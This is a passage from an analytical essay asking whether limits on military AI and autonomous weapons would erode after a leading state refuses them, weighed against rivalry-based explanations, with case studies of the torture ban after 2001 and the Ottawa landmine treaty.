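Lesch mentions autonomous weapons only briefly, but he notes that in the debates over them and over targeted killing, governments and others have struggled to establish which conduct counts as a violation. This is the weakest point in the resilience view, because condemnation cannot restate a rule if nobody can say when a state has broken it. No treaty or committee currently has the job of judging whether a particular strike involved enough human control.

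If the resilience view is right, few states will give up limits on military AI because Washington has refused them. Supporters will object more loudly, and may write a treaty without the largest powers, outside the consensus rules of the Geneva forum. American officials will keep explaining why their weapons meet a standard they say they do not need. In the threshold example, many states would have thresholds above 1, so they would keep the limit even if everyone else dropped it. Such commitment is more plausible where a treaty has members than where governments have only endorsed a declaration. Still, people can be revolted by the idea of machines choosing whom to kill before any treaty exists, just as distaste for poison is older than any ban on gas.

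### The rivalry view: threat and capability decide

A state gives up less by limiting its weapons when its enemy keeps the same limit, so some scholars conclude that states mostly decide whether to keep limits based on what their enemies do. Goldsmith and Posner (1999), in *A Theory of Customary International Law*, take a strong version of this view and deny that states obey custom out of any sense of moral or legal obligation.

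In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), the political scientist James Morrow takes a middle position, arguing that self-interest and shared understandings depend on each other. A rule lasts if each side does best by keeping it as long as the other does, but both must also know what the rule is, and treaties help by stating it publicly. Norms therefore matter in his account, but the leading state has no special role because belligerents enforce the laws of war on each other.

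### Why retaliation can sustain a limit, and when it cannot

The simplest form of the logic is a repeated game in which two adversaries choose each round whether to keep a limit. If both keep it, each receives a payoff R. If both abandon it, each receives a smaller payoff P. If only one abandons it, that state receives the temptation payoff T, which is larger than R, and its adversary receives the lowest payoff of all.

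States also care less about later rounds than about the present one. A payoff one round ahead is worth δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1. A government may have a low δ because it is impatient or because it doubts it will survive to the next round.

Suppose each side keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and then abandons it for good. Keeping the limit forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it yields T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good as breaking it when

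δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, a state needs a discount factor of at least 2/4, or 0.5, to keep the limit. If a new weapon raises the temptation, T, to 9, the minimum becomes 6/8, or 0.75. A government with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep the limit in the first case and break it in the second, though its values and patience have not changed. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin describes the same difference in *Precedent and Custom* (2015), where a short-sighted state takes the immediate gain and ignores the later harm.

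Slow detection also makes restraint harder to sustain. If the adversary notices a breach only after two rounds, the violator collects T twice before retaliation starts, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The minimum δ then rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 when T is 5, and from 0.75 to about 0.87 when T is 9. A higher T and slow detection are both plausible for military AI, because its supporters expect large gains from speed and breaches would be hard to observe.

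The condition contains no term for a leading state. India's partner in this game is Pakistan or China, and South Korea's is North Korea. The United States matters directly to governments that expect to face American forces, above all China and Russia. It can affect others indirectly by changing their payoffs, for example by selling a country's rival a weapon that makes breaking the limit more tempting. This differs from setting an example, because the sale would have the same effect even if the United States praised human control while making it.

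### What Morrow found in twentieth-century wars

Morrow tested his argument on the wars of the twentieth century, scoring how well each side kept the rules on matters such as prisoners, bombing and chemical weapons. He used a four-level scale from full compliance to frequent and major violations. In 1,066 observations, which count each pair of enemies once from each side, the two sides' scores were identical 580 times and more than one level apart only 76 times.

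That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a four-level scale leaves little room to differ. Given how often each level occurs in Morrow's data, roughly three-quarters of the pairs would fall within one level even if the two sides ignored each other. The share with identical scores is more informative, at 54% against about a third expected by chance. The link also remained when Morrow used statistical methods meant to separate each side's influence on the other from other causes.

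He does not describe it as tit-for-tat. Responses often fail to match the violations that provoke them, and in many wars retaliation did not stop either side from committing atrocities. His data also cannot show how often the fear of retaliation prevents violations, because two armies that both behave well might have done so without that fear.

When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's responses were between 28% and 162% stronger than in other cases. The relative power of the two sides had little effect by comparison. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) reports that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to other governments' behavior. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, partly because of aerial bombing. No treaty on aerial bombing has entered into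 force, and democracies ran most of the major campaigns. Morrow takes the pattern as evidence against moral restraint, since a democracy that followed its principles should have complied without a treaty.

This finding matters for military AI because autonomous weapons, like aerial bombing, have no treaty of their own. Morrow's results suggest that democracies will not restrain themselves with these weapons merely because they are democracies. They also suggest that an autonomous weapons treaty would restrain enemies more if both had ratified it, so American and Russian opposition matters even on the rivalry view. A refusal gives an adversary reason not to expect restraint, and Morrow thinks a rule depends partly on a shared expectation of restraint.

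What a rule covered affected compliance about as much as the enemy's conduct did. States kept the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and those on civilians worst. Morrow attributes this to the fact that soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, while any armed soldier can kill a civilian. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the other side cannot tell whether a violation was a soldier's crime or government policy, and may retaliate for something the enemy's government never ordered. He concludes that reciprocity needs clear limits. When at least one side had not ratified a treaty, the two sides responded more strongly to clear violations than to disputed ones.

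Price attributes the restraint over gas to stigma, while Morrow attributes it to central control and the threat of retaliation. These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for AI. A ban on fielding a defined type of autonomous weapon would be more like the ban on gas, because a government decides what its army buys. A rule about how carefully an operator must check each target would be more like the rules protecting civilians, because thousands of tired people would each apply it in their own way. Most of the current debate is about rules on human control, which are harder for enemies to enforce on each other.

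However, Morrow studied how armies fought during wars, and governments usually choose their weapons and treaties in peacetime. His findings support the rivalry view's account of how weapons are used more strongly than its account of which states buy which weapons.

Lawyers would raise a different objection, that states deliberately removed much of this reciprocity from the law after 1945. Peeler recounts in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* that the conference that updated the Geneva Conventions dropped both the resort to reprisals and the clause under which a convention applied only if every warring state had joined it. An enemy's crimes no longer excuse one's own. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) argues, however, that the existing law still depends on reciprocity, because some obligations apply only between states with matching commitments and some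 allow a state to suspend them after a breach. Morrow's evidence concerns what armies do, so it can hold even if the law forbids the retaliation he observed.

### Whether other states can build the weapons

A government also has to be able to make or buy a weapon before it can abandon a limit on it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli have argued for a decade that acquiring weapons is harder than most people assume. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) they examined the industry, organisation and infrastructure that armed drones require, and judged fears about the spread of drone warfare "significantly exaggerated". Their article in *The Diplomat*, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), rejects the premise that American drone strikes would encourage copying, which many commentators had used to argue that the United States needed a new legal code for its own sake. If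 few states could copy the practice, the American example mattered less than its critics feared.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) generalises the argument. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation has got harder, even with globalised trade and cyber espionage, and they support this with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. In War on the Rocks, they attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that much of the knowledge behind an advanced weapon is in the habits of the people who build it. They quote the former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

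The 2016 forecast has not held up well for small drones, which Russia and Ukraine now use in huge numbers. It holds up better for the expensive aircraft with satellite links and ground crews that Gilli and Gilli were mainly writing about. Military AI falls somewhere in between. A program that recognises tanks can run on hardware far cheaper than a stealth fighter, but a system that combines satellite pictures, intercepted messages and target lists for a whole army needs data, staff and testing that few states have. So limits on cheap autonomous drones should come under pressure in many countries at once, while only a handful of governments are in a position to abandon limits on large targeting systems.

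On the rivalry view, the states that abandon limits on military AI will be those with an armed adversary and the means to build or buy the weapons. They will do so when the adversary fields something similar or when war looks near, whatever Washington has announced. Once a war starts, they should breach the limits soon, since Morrow's book *Order within anarchy* finds that violations of the laws of war occur early. Rivals would loosen their limits in response to one another, and a secure ally of the United States might never loosen its own.

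This is close to the argument American officials make when they say that rivals will not wait. It also limits how much blame or credit any one government can take. If the United States accepted a treaty that its adversaries could verify, it would reassure them but do little for a country that fears its neighbour.

### Telling the views apart

Some events would fit more than one view. If China loosened its limits after an American refusal, supporters of the erosion view could say that the United States had weakened the norm, and supporters of the rivalry view could say that China was arming against an enemy. Countries with only one of these reasons to loosen their limits are more useful for telling the two views apart. An American partner with no dangerous neighbour has a leader to follow but little to fear, while a state that distrusts Washington and faces an armed rival has reason to arm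 but little reason to follow the American lead.

The order of events helps to decide between the views only if everyone agrees on when the leading state refused. Russia fielded its V2U attack drone more than a year before Trump ordered the directive rewritten, which seems to favour the rivalry view. But the United States had opposed a treaty for years by then, so anyone who counts that opposition as the refusal can say that the leader moved first. The predictions below are timed from the leading state's first open refusal of the limit in question.

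| View | Who abandons the limit | When | In what order | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Partners of the leading state, undecided governments, and those that wanted an excuse | Soon after the leading state refuses in public and gives reasons | The leading state, then the least committed states, then others at a growing pace | Most governments keep the limit, and those that leave had other reasons |
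| Resilience | Few states, mostly ones that never accepted the limit | At no particular time. Condemnation follows a breach, and compliance may recover over years | No sequence, because states do not leave in response to one another | Governments that had accepted the limit drop it while the rest stay silent |
| Rivalry | States with an armed adversary and the means to build or buy the weapon | When the adversary fields the weapon or war is near, and often early in a war | From one rival to the next, sometimes before the leading state. Secure states go last or never | Secure states follow the leader, or threatened states that could build the weapon hold back while their rivals use it |

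## Torture after 2001: did other states follow the United States?

Of the older limits, the ban on torture is the one most likely to support the erosion view. It was settled law and allowed no exceptions, and after September 2001 the United States, the world's most powerful state, broke it while its lawyers argued that it had not. If a violation like this can weaken a rule everywhere, other governments should have tortured more in the following years or defended torture more openly.

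### The programme and its legal defence

Six days after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the CIA programme. American and Pakistani officials seized its first target, Abu Zubaydah, in Pakistan in March 2002. Over the next four years the CIA and its partners held him in Thailand, Poland, Morocco, Lithuania and Afghanistan, and finally at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. At least 119 people went through the programme. Interrogators deprived prisoners of sleep, staged mock executions and waterboarded some of them, pouring water over a prisoner's covered face to make him feel he was drowning.

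The Convention against Torture defines torture as the intentional infliction of "severe pain or suffering" for purposes such as getting information. On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, a senior Justice Department lawyer, signed a memorandum that took "severe" to mean pain as intense as that of organ failure or death. The legal scholar Harold Koh called this definition "so narrow that it would have exculpated Saddam Hussein".

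Bybee's narrow reading of the torture ban had a precedent. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that five British interrogation techniques used in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman treatment but not torture. Lesch points out that an Israeli commission cited the same judgment in 1987 to defend "moderate physical pressure" on prisoners. So a narrow reading did pass from one government to another, as the erosion view expects, but it came from a court, not a leading state.

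### What governments said and signed

In *Breaking the Ban?*, Schmidt and Sikkink tested all four measures of the norm's strength. The first is whether states say they accept it. No state withdrew from the Convention or from the two regional torture treaties, and more than forty joined the Convention after 2000, bringing its membership to 162 by 2017.

The newcomers did limit their commitments more. Ten of them refused to recognise the authority of the Committee against Torture, the UN body of experts that monitors the treaty, compared with five of the 120 or so earlier members. Four rejected the treaty's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law, as the United States had done in 1994. This is weak evidence that the CIA programme influenced them, because the American reservation came years before it and states that join a treaty late tend to be the reluctant ones. Few other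 members had objected to such reservations before 2000, but 26 did afterwards, and Qatar withdrew the reservations they had criticised.

Schmidt and Sikkink searched 251,287 American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011 to see how other governments reacted in private. About two-thirds date from 2004 to 2008, when the controversy was at its height. The cables are valuable because officials have less reason to posture in private. But the collection contains nothing classified top secret and covers some countries far better than others, so it is better evidence of what kinds of reaction occurred than of how common each was.

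European allies objected, but slowly. For a year starting in August 2002, Dutch officials raised Guantánamo at every human rights meeting with the United States. By 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings. The European Union made no public statement on the secret prisons until December 2006, three months after Bush had admitted they existed, and it made that statement as part of a much longer document.

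Some objections led to delays. Worries about what would happen to captured fighters delayed a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years, and Finland's parliament held up two treaties with Washington until 2007. But Finland and Ireland, which both objected, also let CIA aircraft stop at their airports, and allied governments mostly accepted American assurances until journalists and leaked documents made that difficult.

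A few governments with worse records used the American example to justify their own conduct. In 2004 a European official said that Sudan had taken over the American idea of "illegal combatants", and in 2014 the government of Comoros described its own treatment of prisoners as "enhanced interrogation techniques", the CIA's phrase. More often, such governments used the example to silence criticism. At the UN in 2007, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba all argued that the United States had no standing to lecture them, an argument that only works if torture is wrong. Schmidt and Sikkink found no government that praised torture or declared the ban dead.

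Keating's *Contesting the International Illegitimacy of Torture* (2014), which relies on public statements, also finds that the Bush administration failed to persuade other governments to accept its interpretation of the ban on torture, and that there was no broad shift towards it.

States also continued to build institutions against torture. The number that had given UN human rights investigators a standing invitation to visit rose from 2 in 1999 to 32 in 2001, 94 in 2011 and 117 in 2017. By 2011, 61 states had ratified a new protocol on inspecting places of detention, and 38 had named a national body to carry out inspections. But an invitation is easy to issue, and a government that has issued one can still torture.

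### Whether torture spread

To measure compliance with the torture ban, Schmidt and Sikkink used the CIRI Human Rights Data Project, whose coders scored 202 countries on torture and three other abuses each year from 1981 to 2011. The average torture score worsened mainly between 1981 and 1990, before the United States challenged the ban, and stayed roughly level after 2000.

Schmidt and Sikkink (2018), in the *Supplementary Materials to "Partners in Crime"*, also compared global averages before and after the programme. On the CIRI scale, where 2 is the best score for torture and 0 the worst, the average was 0.69 before 2004 and 0.60 from then on. The difference could be due to chance, and the graphs show that the decline happened in the 1990s. These figures are not evidence that governments in general tortured more because the United States did.

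### What happened in the states that helped

In 2013 the Open Society Justice Initiative, a human rights organisation, identified 53 countries and Hong Kong as having helped the CIA. Thirteen of the countries only let its aircraft stop over. The other forty did more, such as helping to kidnap suspects, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners for the agency. Twelve of those forty were democracies, including Britain, Canada, Germany and Sweden.

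In *Partners in Crime* (2018), Schmidt and Sikkink studied 168 countries from 1992 to 2011. They compared changes in each partner's human rights record after it first helped the CIA with changes in other countries' records over the same period. This method controls for lasting differences between countries and for any shock that affected all countries equally in a given year. They also controlled for wealth, population, civil war, terrorist attacks, political transitions, trade with the United States, and US military aid.

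The table gives their estimates with these controls. Negative numbers mean that partners' records worsened relative to other countries'. Estimates without a label are too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Abuse (range of score) | 28 autocratic partners | 12 democratic partners |
|---|---|---|
| All four combined (0 to 8) | −0.290 (significant) | −0.127 |
| Disappearances (0 to 2) | −0.144 (significant) | +0.038 |
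| Political imprisonment (0 to 2) | −0.119 (borderline) | −0.059 |
| Killings by the state (0 to 2) | −0.055 | −0.059 |
| Torture (0 to 2) | +0.004 | −0.062 |

For autocratic partners, the combined effect is about as large as that of one more armed conflict inside the country, which lowers the score by 0.277. The effect may also build up from year to year, because the model holds the previous year's score constant. It did not vanish when the programme ended in January 2009.

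In the last row, the model surprisingly shows no increase in recorded torture, the abuse that made the programme notorious, even though partners' practice got worse. *Breaking the Ban?* includes a graph in which partners' torture scores worsen relative to other countries', with a jump in 2006 and 2007 in countries such as Algeria, Jordan and Malaysia. However, that comparison has no controls, and the effect disappears in the 2018 model. Schmidt and Sikkink acknowledge this in a note and suggest that disappearances and political imprisonment drove their results.

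One possible reason is that partners copied what they had helped to do, which was mostly to seize people and hold them in secret. Schmidt and Sikkink call this "learning by doing". Kenya had no recorded disappearances in the five years before it joined the programme. In 2007 it detained 85 refugees suspected of terrorist links and sent them to Somalia, which handed them to Ethiopia. The three governments, all of which had worked with the CIA, cut the prisoners off from their families, embassies and the Red Cross, and many were tortured.

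The torture score may also have had little room to fall. Future partners averaged only 0.67 out of 2 before the programme began, and a government that scores zero cannot score lower, however much more it tortures.

Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that democratic institutions protected the democratic partners, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that autocratic partners got worse. Only twelve democracies took part, and on the combined score the margin of error around the estimate for democracies includes the estimate for autocracies. The difference between the two groups is clearer for disappearances.

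### Whether the CIA chose partners that were already abusive

Schmidt and Sikkink tested the objection that the CIA simply recruited governments that already abused prisoners by comparing the forty future partners with all other states in 1998–2000. The partners' average torture score was 0.67 and the other states' was 0.65. On the combined score, the averages were 4.47 and 4.69. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences in wealth, terrorism, civil war, American trade or American military aid. The only significant difference was in population, as the typical partner had more than twice as many people as the typical non-partner.

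That rules out the crudest version of the objection, but the two groups still differed. The partners were less democratic on average (1.2 against 3.1 on a scale from −10 to 10) and did worse on political imprisonment. Both differences could be due to chance, but they are in the direction a sceptic would expect.

Some partners also shared American priorities before 2001. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Security-Civil Liberties Trade-offs* (2018), Britain, Poland and Romania abstained with the United States in 1999 on a UN resolution about human rights and terrorism. The Netherlands and Norway, which did not take part in the programme, voted in 2000 for a resolution on the Geneva Conventions that the United States opposed. A government's past record of abuse may therefore be a poor guide to whether it would have become harsher after 2001 anyway.

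The timing gives some support to the claim that the United States influenced its partners. Autocratic partners and other autocracies followed similar trends until the partners began to help the United States, and then diverged. When Schmidt and Sikkink counted years from each country's first involvement, most of the effects grew. Political imprisonment was a partial exception, because the gap there seemed to come mostly from improvement in other autocracies.

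They do not claim to prove that the programme caused the change. A government that felt threatened after 2001 might have both helped the CIA and locked up its own opponents for that reason. The Gambia, which helped the CIA in 2002, arrested at least 27 people after an alleged coup attempt in 2006 and tortured some of them. When an American official complained, the speaker of its parliament compared this to Guantánamo. But the government had an obvious motive of its own, and nobody can tell whether it would have behaved differently without the American example.

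### What reports of hidden acts can show

Torturers hide what they do, so every score in these studies depends on what Amnesty International and the US State Department managed to learn and chose to publish. A government that lets investigators in may look worse than one that keeps them out. A second dataset, which corrects for monitors becoming stricter over time, shows human rights improving worldwide since the Cold War, while the uncorrected CIRI scores are flat. Neither dataset shows a global decline after 2001, but both show autocratic partners getting worse.

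The State Department was also assessing the United States' own partners, and may have been lenient. On a separate five-point scale, autocratic partners' records worsened by 0.17 when coders used Amnesty's reports and by 0.12 when they used the State Department's. The difference is consistent with leniency, but it is well within the margin of error.

Reports of the CIA programme itself might also have lowered partners' scores. To check, Schmidt and Sikkink searched the reports for the names of 136 known prisoners and found 19. Dropping the 48 yearly country scores based on reports that named a prisoner made no real difference. Schmidt and Sikkink add that the scores cover governments' abuse of their own citizens, so foreigners whom a partner tortured for the CIA should not count. This makes the scores a better test of whether abuse spread, but a poor record of the programme.

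The CIRI scores end in 2011, so these studies cannot show whether the effect lasted.

### Why fear of prosecution mattered

Schmidt and Sikkink attribute much of the European resistance to officials' fear that helping the Americans would get them into legal trouble. In 2004 an Irish official warned that if a plane carrying prisoners used Shannon airport, government lawyers might conclude that Ireland itself had violated the torture conventions. To judge the risk of complicity, Britain began requiring the US embassy to request permission for every intelligence flight through the country.

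These fears proved justified. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a man in Milan and sending him to Egypt, where he was tortured. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that a CIA team's treatment of Khaled El-Masri at Skopje airport amounted to torture and held Macedonia responsible. The court later ruled against Poland, Italy, Romania and Lithuania. Officials who showed restraint while the programme was running were reacting to what they thought courts might do, since these judgments came only after it had ended.

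Voters also put pressure on governments. Rebecca Cordell found that left-of-centre governments, particularly in democracies, suffered more politically than right-of-centre ones when their part in the programme came out. She thinks left-of-centre supporters had expected their governments to protect civil liberties. Complicity therefore hurts a government at elections only where enough voters object to it.

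An autocratic partner had little to fear from courts or voters. The same difference between autocratic and democratic partners may matter for allies that join in American military AI, since they too would be participants, not just observers.

### How a UN committee sharpened the rule

The Committee against Torture reviews reports from governments and human rights groups, questions officials and publishes its conclusions, but it cannot issue binding judgments. In 2006 it reviewed the United States, using more than 3,000 pages from non-governmental organisations. It told the United States to rescind every technique that amounted to torture or cruel treatment, and named waterboarding, sexual humiliation, the use of dogs to induce fear and "short shackling", which means chaining a prisoner in a cramped position.

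The dispute also led the Committee to write a general rule. Its members had long been reluctant to do so, and some preferred to decide case by case. According to Lesch, work on General Comment No. 2 began in earnest only in 2006, in response to the American violations and a long argument with Israel. The comment, adopted in 2008, closed the gaps that American lawyers had tried to use. It applies the Convention to any territory a state controls in fact, including secret prisons abroad, and allows no exception for terrorism or war. It also makes the ban on lesser ill-treatment as absolute as the ban on torture, so a state can't avoid the prohibition by classifying a technique as lesser ill-treatment.

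The UN General Assembly endorsed these points in 2008, and human rights courts have cited the comment. The US State Department published a detailed critique denying that the comment had legal force. In 2014, however, American officials returned to the Committee and accepted that "enhanced interrogation" had been torture.

Lesch makes a good case that the violation left the written rule clearer than before. But clarity is only part of a norm's strength, and the committee's comment did not stop autocratic partners from abusing prisoners. No comparable committee interprets what human control over weapons requires.

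### Why the American reading of self-defence succeeded

In the same years, the United States did persuade other governments to reinterpret a different rule. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack". Before 2001, most governments thought an attack counted only if another state was heavily involved. Washington wanted the term to cover attacks by terrorists whom a state willingly shelters.

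The United States had used force in response to terrorist attacks before 2001. In 1986 it bombed Libya after a bomb in a Berlin nightclub killed three people, two of them American soldiers. France and Spain closed their airspace to the American aircraft, and 79 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn the raid. In 1998 the United States struck Afghanistan and Sudan after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies. Most allies supported the 1998 strikes or stayed silent, but Russia, China and the Arab League objected.

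After September 2001 the argument succeeded. NATO invoked its collective defence clause for the first time, and Russia and China signalled support for using force in Afghanistan. Only a few governments openly opposed it, among them Iraq, Iran and Cuba. But when the United States told the Security Council that it might need to act against other states too, even Britain refused to extend the argument beyond Afghanistan.

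Both disputes involved the same leading state, the same enemy and largely the same audience, so American power alone cannot explain why the American reading of the law prevailed on self-defence and failed on torture. The United States argued openly for a new reading of self-defence that any state could use, and before attacking it presented evidence and made demands of the Taliban government. But it kept its use of torture secret and sought an exception for itself, so it had no public argument to offer other states until leaks forced it to explain. Officials first asked allies to trust American values and then, as more came out, argued that harsh methods saved lives. By then allied governments had become more critical, and Britain and Germany were among those calling for the closure of Guantánamo.

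The rules also differed, since "armed attack" was open to interpretation while the torture ban allowed no exceptions. The attacks had changed many governments' minds about how dangerous a terrorist group could be, but not about whether torture was acceptable. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. Still, the torture case alone does not show that a leading state cannot change a rule, because an open argument about a vague rule has succeeded with governments that shared the same fear.

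### The ban inside the United States

The case that the norm against torture eroded is stronger for the United States itself than for other states. McKeown's claim that many Americans came to accept torture fits a 2014 poll, cited by Johnson, Mora and Schmidt (2016), in which a majority thought the CIA's use of torture was justified. In 2016 Donald Trump campaigned on bringing back methods "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding".

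The international ban on torture survived after 2001, contrary to what Panke and Petersohn's account would predict. On their account, a precise norm should disappear when stronger challengers attack it in a changing environment, which is a fair description of the ban's situation. They could reply that the challengers were weaker than they looked, because China and other powers condemned the American conduct and European courts supported the ban.

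A more serious objection is that compliance with the ban was already too low to fall much further. In 2014 Amnesty International reported torture in 141 countries. A flat global average for torture may mean that the norm survived, or that most torturers had always largely ignored it.

American policy eventually changed. The Justice Department withdrew the Bybee memorandum in 2004. In 2005 Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which prohibited cruel treatment of prisoners anywhere in the world and required military interrogators to follow the Army Field Manual. The manual forbids physical force. But the act also protected officials from prosecution for what they had already done, Bush reserved the right to interpret it in light of the need to prevent attacks, and the CIA kept using coercive methods until November 2007. On 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, Barack Obama ordered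 all interrogators to follow the manual and closed the CIA's prisons. His administration did not hold officials to account for the programme, and Schmidt and Sikkink think this has kept the norm against torture weaker in the United States and elsewhere. Congress made the manual binding on every agency in 2015.

Those rules held when a president wanted to change them. A draft order that leaked early in 2017 would have started a review of whether to reopen the CIA programme. Trump never carried it out, largely because military and foreign policy officials, including his defense secretary, James Mattis, resisted. But in 2018 he appointed Gina Haspel, who had overseen torture at a secret prison, to run the CIA. No public American statement between then and late 2026 appears to have revived the legal arguments of 2002.

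## Landmines: a ban that the largest powers never joined

The United States broke the torture ban when it was settled law, but it never joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Russia and China never joined either. The treaty's members still destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the United States came close to following the ban without joining. But in 2025 five European members gave notice that they were leaving, Ukraine claimed to suspend the treaty, and the Pentagon dropped its limits on where it would use mines. The order of these decisions and the reasons for them help show whether the members were following Washington or reacting to Russia.

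### A treaty written without the main users

Governments first tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every state had to agree. The heaviest users would not accept a ban, so in 1996 the talks produced a protocol that only regulated mines. It requires, for example, that antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery destroy or deactivate themselves after a time.

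Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then went around that forum. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa in October 1996 and closed the conference by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. A coalition of small and middle powers wrote it with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. It entered into force in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

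The drafters could write an unusually strict text because they worked without the objectors. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and they cannot attach reservations.

That strictness also gave the objectors a reason to stay out. *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* (Groves and Bromund, 2010), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that the ban would weaken South Korea's defence and that the way governments had made the treaty undermined responsible diplomacy and American sovereignty. The second objection would apply equally to a treaty on autonomous weapons that supporters wrote outside the Geneva forum.

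### What the ban achieved

Most figures on the treaty's record come from Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual research report. According to the 2026 edition, cited in Global Rift, 94 states have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with land contaminated by antipersonnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. Human Rights Watch (2024) adds that fewer states make the mines and that the trade in them has virtually ended.

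Casualty counts are a poorer guide to the norm's strength, because old mines can still hurt people even if governments respect the ban today. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a mine-clearing charity. That was 10% more than in 2024 and the highest figure since 2020. Most of the increase came from Syria, where the count rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. In Myanmar, which again had the most casualties of any country, the count fell from 2,029 to 1,891.

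Use by states outside the treaty is better evidence. Russia and Myanmar have used antipersonnel mines extensively in their current wars, and Iran and North Korea have used them too. In 2023 Russia also became the first state to vote against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024).

### How the United States came close to complying

Bower's *Norms without the great powers* (2015) concludes that the mine ban changed the behaviour of great powers that rejected it, including the United States. His later book, as summarised in E-International Relations' *Review*, finds that several non-members partly adapted to the ban and said they supported an eventual complete prohibition. He cautions that others tried to avoid the treaty by relying on looser legal rules that let them keep using mines in some conditions.

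In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower explains the American case as "rhetorical entrapment", in which campaigners exploit the gap between what a government says and what it does. Campaign groups and sympathetic American politicians drew officials into a long debate about the harm mines do to civilians. Officials who accepted that the harm mattered had to explain why the United States kept the weapon. Successive administrations tried to reduce the criticism by tightening American policy, and by 2014 the United States had adopted almost all of the ban's terms without joining the treaty.

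Some of this has a simpler explanation. American forces have barely used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, six years before the treaty, so the United States gave up little by renouncing them. It kept one exception, for the Korean Peninsula, where it thought it needed mines. Bower's account better explains why Washington announced limits at all, since an army can stop using a weapon without promising anything. But Russia, which also stayed outside the treaty, used mines on a huge scale once it was fighting a war in which they helped. The ban seems to have influenced countries outside it mainly where they gave up little by following it.

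### American policy from 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the Obama administration said it would stop making or buying antipersonnel mines and would not use them outside Korea. In January 2020 the Trump administration replaced that policy with one allowing production and use in future conflicts, as the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* describes. The European Union, whose members all belonged to the treaty at the time, called the use of mines anywhere "completely unacceptable". Joe Biden restored the Korea-only rule in 2022.

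Biden then broke his own policy. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that he approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine in November 2024, and that his defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, said Ukraine needed help to slow the Russian advance. The United States had not joined the treaty banning these mines, but Ukraine had, and the treaty forbids its members from acquiring them.

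The latest reversal came on 2 December 2025, when Pete Hegseth signed the US Department of War memo *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025). The memo records that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy and calls mines a "force multiplier" against larger enemy forces. It removes all geographic limits, lets regional commanders authorise use, and ends the destruction of mines that still work. Hegseth gave officials 90 days to recommend a permanent policy.

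The interim policy still limits American forces to mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up mechanism to deactivate them. Commanders may authorise their use only in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. The Pentagon argues that these mines pose no long-term danger, while ordnance experts warn that their safety mechanisms often fail, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

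In March 2026, photographs from southern Iran showed American anti-tank mines in a residential area near Shiraz, apparently the first American use of landmines in more than two decades (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Ottawa Treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, but the system that scatters them can also carry antipersonnel mines. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether it had carried any, and what American policy now was, a month after the 90 days had run out.

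All these limits existed only as executive policy, so each new president could replace them with a memorandum. The American rules on interrogation lasted longer because Congress had written them into law.

The United States also supported the ban with money. In 2024 it was the largest donor to mine clearance and aid for victims, although it gave over a third less than in 2023. It froze this funding in 2025, according to UN News (2025). Some clearance programmes closed, so the freeze weakened the treaty's work, but it didn't persuade any member to change its mind about mines.

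### Five members leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty, and two weeks later Finland's government announced its own plan to leave. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Lithuania had also just left the treaty on cluster munitions.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
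| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
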